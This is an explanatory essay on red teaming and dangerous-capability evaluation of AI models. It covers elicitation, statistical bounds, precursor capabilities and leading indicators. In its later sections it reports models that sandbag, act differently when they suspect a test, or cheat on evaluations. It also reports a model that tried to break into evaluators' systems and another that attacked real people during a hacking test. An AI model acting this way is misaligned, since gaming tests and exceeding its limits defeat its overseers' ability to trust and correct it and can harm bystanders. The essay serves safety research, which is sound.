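# Red teaming as early warning: when a finding about an AI model should trigger a decision

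## Red teaming and the case for using it as early warning

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or probing a system, as an adversary would, to learn what it can do or how it fails. Armed forces and computer-security specialists used it for decades before AI companies took it up. Since about 2022, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have red-teamed their own products, and government institutes and independent groups now test them too. Much of this work is meant to find faults that a developer can correct, but some of it tests for abilities that people could misuse to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Such a finding can serve as a warning, because if a model can almost do a dangerous task, its successor may be able to do it easily.

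### Origins

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from the Prussian army, which adopted a tabletop war game called Kriegsspiel in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

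Military planners used such exercises to look ahead as well as to find weak spots. Between 1923 and 1935, the US Naval War College played a series of games which suggested that aircraft carriers could act on their own, when most officers saw them as support for battleships. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, reported in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that the games affected what the navy bought, so the country had carriers to fall back on after Pearl Harbor. The board also described a team that the navy set up in the early 1970s to work out how the Soviet Union might endanger American missile submarines. The team reasoned from physics and engineering about what an enemy could do, whether or not anyone had seen the enemy do it.

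Computer security adopted the method in the same decade. In 1974 the US Air Force published the results of an attack on Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Karger and Schell, who carried out the attack, explain in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the Air Force had offered to fund better security, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, had declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. The attack was meant to provide evidence that it wasn't. Karger and Schell found flaws and also planted a hidden entry point in a development machine, which Honeywell unknowingly shipped to a computer in the Pentagon. From this they predicted that professional attackers would come to prefer malicious software, delivered through updates, start-up routines or compilers. Over the next thirty years, attackers did all of this.

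*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended applying the practice to AI. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) described an automated version in which one model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic red teamed a chatbot by hand. They paid 324 crowdworkers to coax harmful statements out of it and collected 38,961 attempts. A 2023 US presidential order, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities.

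### What red teaming is not

A capability evaluation is a structured test of how well a model can do a given task. Every model gets the same problems and scoring, so results can be compared across models. Red teaming is more open-ended because the tester chooses each move based on what the last one revealed. Each method informs the other. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes turning what experts learn into automated evaluations as an important aim of expert red teaming.

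Red teams also attack safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk, such as a filter that blocks answers about making weapons. Attacking the filter tests how well it holds, but not how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, includes expert attacks of this kind among its precautions in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. To measure the underlying ability in 2023, Anthropic gave biosecurity experts an interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public product. The distinction matters for any warning because a dangerous model behind a good filter can look as safe in use as a harmless model behind a poor one.

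In an audit, an independent party judges whether a system, or a claim about it, meets some standard. A red team, by contrast, may stop once it has found one way in, so nobody should draw conclusions about the parts of the system it doesn't mention. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, repeats an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about weaknesses. Anthropic (2025) did something closer to an audit when it had METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review its report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and published the review alongside the report.

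Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. In its 2023 project, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who had to learn to prompt the model and get around its refusals before they could assess its knowledge.

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

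A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking a model's abilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one. OpenAI's, for example, requires strong safeguards before release for any model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

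### Repair and prediction

A developer can use a red-teaming finding to repair the model under test. Ganguli and colleagues include this use in their definition of red teaming, in which red teamers probe for harmful outputs and the developer then updates the model to avoid them. A developer can also use a finding to predict what this model, or the next one, will make possible. In June 2025, Fortune reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its "high" risk class for biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then placed ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, in that class.

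One red-teaming project can both improve a system's defences and forecast future risks. The Multics attack led to a hardened version of the system and a forecast about malicious software. Anthropic's 2023 work on biology led to training changes and new filters, which the company put into its public model. It also produced a forecast that the risks might materialise within two to three years if nobody mitigated them.

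The same red-teaming result can be useful for repairing models but much less useful for forecasting. Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no trend with size. This is good news about the training method for someone interested in repair, but a forecaster learns little from it, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to, and the larger model is probably more capable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends that developers test throughout development, since tests of the finished product, after safety training, can miss capabilities the model still has.

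### The argument from time

Shevlane and his twenty co-authors, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, made one of the first full cases for early warning. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed that before training a new leading model, a developer should test weaker ones, including its earlier models and small experimental ones, and try to forecast the results for the planned model. It should repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, it can look for the cause, change the training method, settle for a smaller model, or delay or pause the run.

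Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) applied the same reasoning to models already in use. Across four releases in a year, the company saw early warning signs in cybersecurity and biology, but it judged that its models did not yet substantially raise risks to national security. It said the models were getting closer to the level at which its policy calls for stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, and that it was investing to have those safeguards ready in time. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

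An argument with three premises underlies both documents: dangerous abilities grow quickly and developers only partly foresee them, safeguards take months to build, and testers see a new ability before the public does. The conclusion is that testing is useful mainly because it gives developers time to build safeguards. Each of these steps can be disputed.

#### Do abilities grow fast and unforeseen?

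The growth in Claude's hacking and virology capabilities is well documented. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking exercises written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public set, Anthropic's best model solved about five percent of the problems in early 2024 and about a third a year later. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Claude went from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them.

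But most of the warning in the red team's March 2025 report came from trends in test scores, which anyone could have plotted without attacking the model. The red teaming itself gave less clear results. Some biodefence experts saw that the model knew more about certain aspects of weaponisation, while others found too many critical failures in its attack plans for them to succeed from start to finish.

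The premise that a dangerous ability can arrive without notice also weakens the argument, because testing weaker models gives no warning if they show no sign of the ability. Shevlane and colleagues concede that some abilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasting from small models much harder. The argument therefore depends on cases in which an ability leaves traces in today's model that no existing score detects.

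Red teaming can catch abilities that a model is one tool or technique away from having. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had Claude attack simulated networks of about fifty machines. Claude failed without help. With Incalmo, a set of software tools the researchers had written, it followed simple instructions and reproduced an attack much like a known large theft of personal data from a credit agency. A score for the unaided model would have recorded only the failure. The experiment showed that Claude had lacked planning and the ability to handle tools, and Anthropic expected later models to supply some of that themselves. Red teaming also helps people decide which abilities to measure over time, and the 2023 sessions with biologists partly served that purpose. These uses give red teaming a role in prediction, though a smaller one than its advocates suggest.

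#### Do safeguards take months?

The Defense Science Board called forecasting "unfortunately necessary" because medium and large organisations change very slowly, and estimated that a major change takes half a decade. The improved version of Multics, for example, passed its government security evaluation in 1985, eleven years after the published attack. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and was one of Shevlane's co-authors, said the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place was still a critical challenge.

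AI companies can move faster than navies, however. Anthropic's 2023 project took about six months, and by the end the company had identified the danger and added filters to its public model. Its March 2025 report gives no figure for how long the stricter safeguards would take. Months is a reasonable guess, but none of these documents includes a measurement.

A stronger objection is that a developer who knows it will eventually need safeguards can start building them now, without waiting for a finding. OpenAI has said it would not "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurs before deciding on safeguards, which supports building early but does not by itself justify testing early. However, safeguards can make a model less helpful. Ganguli and colleagues found a basic tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model can be perfectly harmless by refusing to help. A filter on biology,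 for example, will sometimes block a student or a vaccine researcher. Developers who accept these drawbacks, and compete with others who may not, want grounds for choosing which safeguard to build and when. A finding can provide those grounds, even if the developer could have started building without it.

#### Do testers get there first?

Developers have a model before anyone else, so they can test it during training. They can also test versions that rarely refuse requests, as Anthropic did in its trials of biological uplift. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. For any one model, testers can start before the public does, by at least the length of the pre-release period.

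Testers who get a model before attackers do may still not be the first to discover what it can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as a case of "capability overhang", an ability that is present before the research community realises it. An attacker who had found the technique earlier would have known about the ability before any tester did. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that real attackers already use AI to help with or automate parts of their operations.

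Testers often search narrowly. Roughly 50 of Ganguli's 324 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, and Feffer and colleagues found that testers under time pressure kept returning to areas where they could easily get harmful outputs. Some recent models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to the press release that AAP carried.

Testers may therefore have only a short lead on a released model, and they have none on tricks that users discover later. Their lead is much more secure when a finding concerns the next model, because attackers may learn about today's Claude as fast as Anthropic does but have no access to the model in training. The argument for early warning thus depends heavily on predicting a later model's behavior from an earlier one's, and this is the part of the argument that abilities emerging only at scale weaken most.

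#### Is time the main thing testing buys?

Most red teams look for flaws to fix rather than for early warnings that should trigger a decision. The 2023 presidential order defined red teaming that way, and in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, broad hunts for "harmful" behaviour were more common than investigations of a specific danger. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies test what they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone committed to it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that some red teaming also serves to reassure the public, governments and investors, and Feffer and colleagues think that offering it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

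When a weakness found by red teaming can be fixed, the fix usually matters more than the warning, because it protects users at once. But Sinha and colleagues observe that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade to defend image-recognition systems against images altered to fool them, with little progress. A dangerous ability is even harder to fix, because the knowledge of virology that could help an attacker also helps a laboratory. Without a fix, the developer can only put protections around the model, restrict who may use it, or hold it back, and early warning helps with all three.

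So the claim holds for severe dangers that developers cannot simply patch, provided the finding is informative about future models. Anthropic's record offers one rough check. In July 2023 it forecast that biological risks might become real in two to three years, and 22 months later it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards. This does not confirm the forecast, because a company can tighten its safeguards without proof that the danger has arrived. But the safeguards did exist by the time Anthropic decided it needed them.

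## What a finding proves and what its absence does not

If testers get a model to break into a computer network, and check that it succeeded, they know the model has this ability, at least with the prompts and tools they used. If they fail, they learn much less, because the model may be incapable or they may have stopped too early, used poor tools or overlooked the approach that works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can put a lower bound on a model's abilities, since the model can do at least what it did, but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model.

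Results also depend on how long testers keep trying. Red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. A team that gave up after an hour would have found no universal jailbreak in the later generation, even though every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

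### Ruled in, ruled out and cannot rule out

Testers can show that a model has an ability by producing one verified success under conditions close to the real threat. To rule the ability out, they need good reason to believe that no attacker they are worried about could get the model to use it. When they can do neither, they say that they cannot rule it out.

A model's failure on a test is not enough to rule out an ability, so evaluators also make an argument about how wrong the test could be. METR did this in late 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated this model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. One danger it was checking for was AI that speeds up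 AI research more than tenfold, and METR thought that even a horizon just under 20 hours would be too short for that. The estimate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, attackers won't find any that the evaluators couldn't. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further, and these could be enough against amateurs. But a government with large resources might match the evaluators, and anyone who steals the model's files gets much the same access. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

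A verdict of "cannot rule out" depends on the tests as well as the model. Even a harmless model can receive it if the available tests are too easy to distinguish it from a model that almost has the dangerous ability. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of such a verdict, without having shown that the model needed them.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a harmful answer from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 percent, that chance is about 4.9 percent. A success rate above 1 percent would produce 300 failures less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly three divided by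 the number of attempts.

A 1 percent success rate would mean 10,000 successes in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. An attack that works once in 100,000 tries has a 0.3 percent chance of turning up in 300 attempts, yet it would work about ten times in a million uses.

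Even these figures overstate what the testing shows. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are not independent, and testers may learn little more from them than from a handful of different ideas. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble what users will do, but a real attacker learns from each failure and changes approach.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each attempt came to working. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may draw a harmful answer on the two-hundredth. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. Even when every attempt in a test failed, some prompts may have a probability of 1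 percent and others almost zero. The method uses these differences to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.
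2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share *S* of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the size of the real deployment. Among *n* prompts, the worst should lie roughly where *S* = 1/*n*, so its score is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Reversing step 2 turns this score back into a probability.

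Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the top prompt in a hundred works 0.1 percent of the time and the top prompt in a thousand works 1 percent of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the tenfold increase in prompts reduces the logarithm's magnitude by a third. If each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, the top prompt in 10,000 will work nearly 5 percent of the time, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 13 percent.

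The same line also gives an estimate of the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when users send each prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. If 10,000 prompts each work 0.05 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these with what happened in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. But some misses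 were large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is a poor measure of useful help. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would work more than half the time. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, the method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

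These are good results for a forecast of something that testers haven't yet seen, but they rest on strong assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as real ones, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or users find new applications. The line depends on just ten data points, so an unusual sample can change its slope. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while models in use answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for larger extrapolations, but they lacked the resources to check.

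The method corrects only for the size of the test. If testers use poor tools, or if the model behaves differently under test, the elicitation probabilities are wrong, and any forecast extrapolated from them will be wrong too.

### Weak elicitation

Better tools can turn near-total failure into success without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave it a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent of those flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Further training after the main training run can also make a model perform like a much larger one.

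That example dates from 2024, but the choice of scaffold still made a large difference in METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR tried both its usual scaffold and OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and varied other choices to see how much the result would change.

| What METR changed | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
| Used OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | under 1 h |
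| Left out seven tasks with faults | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |

An evaluator who relied on the developer's own scaffold, Codex, to get the best performance from the model would have got less than half of METR's figure. METR thinks Codex suits a different way of working from the one its tasks require. METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its largest allowance so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so more computing of the same kind would probably not have changed the result much.

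Such checks are the best available way to address weak elicitation, and here they all left the estimate well below the level that worried METR. But they can only cover methods the evaluator has thought of. For other methods, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and does badly so that its developers settle for weak security. AISI's evidence up to the end of 2025 showed that sandbagging was a real possibility, but not that it had caused dangers to be missed. Models could sometimes underperform when told to, but AISI had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming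 to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm CMS.

When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it looked for sandbagging, or deliberate failure on tests. METR had an AI system check for signs of this in the reasoning that GPT-5, like many current models, writes out before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped establish that sandbagging was unlikely and uncovered many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether its measurements could be misleading.

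OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR had some evidence of its own that the model was not sandbagging, since its scores fitted the trend of earlier models and roughly matched other tests. A sandbagging model might have fallen noticeably short, but METR called its evidence on this point weak.

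Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning shows what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. So METR's review of GPT-5 may be harder to repeat with later models.

Evaluators can instead train a model on correct solutions to make it show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known types of software flaw, where people can supply the solutions. It can't work for attacks that no human has discovered, because nobody has examples to train on. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an exercise called an auditing game. Developers now regularly cover the problem in their reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),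 for instance, has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can also spoil a test without hiding any ability. If it suspects it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users. In one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure comes from December 2026 work on monitoring that AISI introduced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and it appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

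Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where a model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because nobody can correct the test results for the effect without such an estimate.

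If a model suspects it is being tested, tests of what it *will* do become less reliable than tests of what it *can* do. A model that solves a hard hacking problem has the ability whether or not it noticed the test, and one that noticed would have to fail on purpose to hide it. It is much easier for a suspicious model to behave well. AISI faced this problem when it tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither model tried to do so spontaneously, but AISI said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour.

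Evaluators have responded partly by collecting evidence outside formal tests. OpenAI, for example, monitors its models during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for analysing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse.

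Outside evaluators need much more access for this work than for a test of the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they should have the same access as employees, because some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release. A clean record of internal use, like a clean test result, only puts an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves. But records of internal use can cover far more attempts than a test, under conditions closer to real use.

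### Successes that mislead

Testers can also give a success too much weight. The biosecurity experts who tested Anthropic's model in 2023 had judgement that a novice lacks. When such an expert coaxes out an answer and corrects it, the result shows what the expert and the model can do together. Claude's successful attacks on simulated networks likewise showed what it could do with Incalmo, a software tool. But software is easy to copy, so help from a tool is less reason to dismiss a finding than help from a rare expert.

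A model can also pass a test without working out the answer, if the solution was in its training data or if the model exploits a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported on 475 runs with each of five leading models and found that all five had cheated. The rates included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to scenarica's newsletter post *the purchasable half*. AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. A score from that test would not have measured the intended skill, but the attempt was itself a finding.

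Cheating can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to R&D World, the estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were left out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. About seven months earlier, counting cheating as success rather than failure had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about 40 percent.

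A model can succeed without cheating in a test that is easier than the real world. METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automated check but very rarely passed human review. METR has also seen agents solve hard, hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Success on a tidy, automatically scored task therefore shows that a model can do that task, but testers need more evidence before concluding that it could attack a defended target.

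An incident at AISI in July 2026 gives developers reason to be cautious about dismissing bad conduct in a test on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt. During a hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

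## What makes a finding a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the danger it predicts arrives. Economists watch building permits, for example, because builders apply for them months before a house goes up. Red teamers need a leading indicator to give a warning, and an accurate finding may not be one. They may know exactly what a model can do today without knowing whether or when anyone will come to harm from it.

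A finding about an AI model is a valid leading indicator if it meets five conditions:

- It changes before the danger does.
- Someone has set out a causal path from it to the harm.
- It has predicted correctly before.
- It is specific enough to show what to prepare for.
- It still works once developers train their models towards it.

### The conditions at work

The timing condition excludes some of the most convincing evidence. A count of attacks in which criminals used AI is a lagging indicator, since it can rise only after the attacks have happened. Test scores can rise sooner. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9 percent in its June 2024 version and 33.6 percent in its October version, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Developers can look even earlier by measuring, during training, how well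 a model predicts the next word of a scientific text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this method in *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

A rising virology score matters only if good answers help someone do what they otherwise couldn't. The fear is roughly that a novice who is stuck in the laboratory describes the problem to a model, gets the advice an expert would have given, and carries on until they have made a virus. Writing down these steps shows where the novice could fail. They may describe the problem badly, lack the manual skill to follow the advice, or not notice that it is wrong.

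Few AI measurements have a track record. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can't yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark, or standard test, will translate into real-world abilities. In biology, a large laboratory trial in 2025 offered a rare check, and models helped far less than most forecasters had expected.

General measures tend not to be specific enough. If a model improves sharply on graduate-level science questions, its developer learns that more testing is due, but not whether to prepare for hacking or poisoning. Claude's attacks on simulated networks, carried out with the Incalmo software, were more useful because they pointed to a particular danger, data theft by a model with the right tools.

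The condition about training reflects Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers want models that are good at biology, and if they train on material close to the test questions, scores can rise faster than useful ability. Training a model to refuse can also hide an ability from a test, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions that rarely refuse. Once models get nearly everything right, the score has little room left to rise.

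These conditions also distinguish an indicator from an anecdote, which is a single striking case. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, for instance, describes GPT-5 working with the start-up Red Queen Bio to improve a method for copying DNA. The result came from a real laboratory, but one case gives neither a rate nor a trend. If OpenAI repeated the exercise with every new model under the same conditions, the results might become an indicator.

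A benchmark record is only the highest score so far. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result doesn't show whether a model becomes dangerous when it beats half of the experts, when it beats nearly all of them, or only when it can also teach a beginner to use a pipette.

### Precursor capabilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes getting earlier warning by looking for the parts of a dangerous ability before the whole appears. It defines a precursor as a "but for" skill, one without which the model couldn't perform the dangerous action. It orders these skills from basic abilities to those just short of a "red line". It suggests that developers tell government AI institutes about each precursor as soon as they find it, before releasing the model, and that companies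 use precursors as finer-grained triggers in their safety policies.

The logic of a necessary skill is lopsided. If a model lacks the skill, it lacks the dangerous ability too. If it has the skill, it may or may not have the rest. When the dangerous ability *D* can't exist without the precursor *P*, the probability of *D* in a model that has *P* is

Pr(*D* | *P*) = Pr(*D*) / Pr(*P*).

Suppose one in twenty future models will have the dangerous ability. If half of all models have the precursor, finding it raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to only 10 percent. If one model in ten has the precursor, finding it raises the probability to 50 percent. But a skill that rare is likely to appear only shortly before the dangerous ability does. Developers therefore have to choose between earlier warning and stronger evidence.

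It is also hard to be sure that a skill is necessary. A tester who treated planning as a "but for" skill would have wrongly ruled out Claude's network attacks, because Incalmo made up for much of Claude's weakness in planning. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem with combinations of models, since an attacker could use one model to generate ideas and another to carry them out. A precursor is necessary only for a particular set-up of model, tools and human help, so developers should recheck it whenever the set-up changes.

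### One bottleneck or the whole threat

The Frontier Model Forum divides tests of dangerous abilities by how much of the threat they cover. A *bottleneck assessment* tests one skill, such as troubleshooting in virology, that experts believe is a barrier for attackers trying to cause serious harm. A *threat simulation* has people or AI agents attempt a long stretch of the attack, using harmless substitutes, often with a comparison group that works without the model. The Forum also describes a kind of test that requires fewer resources, which compares a new model's scores with those of earlier models.

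| Kind of test | Time it takes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier models | Days | Scores may have little to do with harm |
| Single bottleneck | Days to a couple of weeks | Experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck |
| Threat simulation | Over a year, for the largest laboratory trial | Few participants succeed, so chance can hide an effect |

A bottleneck test gives early warning because a model can acquire the skill being tested before it has the complete ability, and because testers can finish in time for a release. The evidence is strongest when the model fails, provided that the experts are right about the bottleneck and the testers have tried hard to bring out the model's ability. A pass is weaker evidence because other obstacles may still stop an attacker.

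A simulation doesn't depend on guessing which obstacle matters most, because participants face all the obstacles the organisers included. But even a good simulation removes some by giving participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

The Forum suggests moving from cheaper tests to more demanding ones as models pass them. This is a sensible way to save money, but developers then begin the slowest test when they have the least time. A developer that waits until its model has passed every bottleneck test might not get simulation results until after release. The Forum also thinks it may be better to run simulations periodically, to measure the general level of risk, than to run them for each model.

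### Biology: from knowledge to the bench

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer use those tests to argue strongly that risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that risk is high either.

Models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent of them said they had little difficulty getting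 information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

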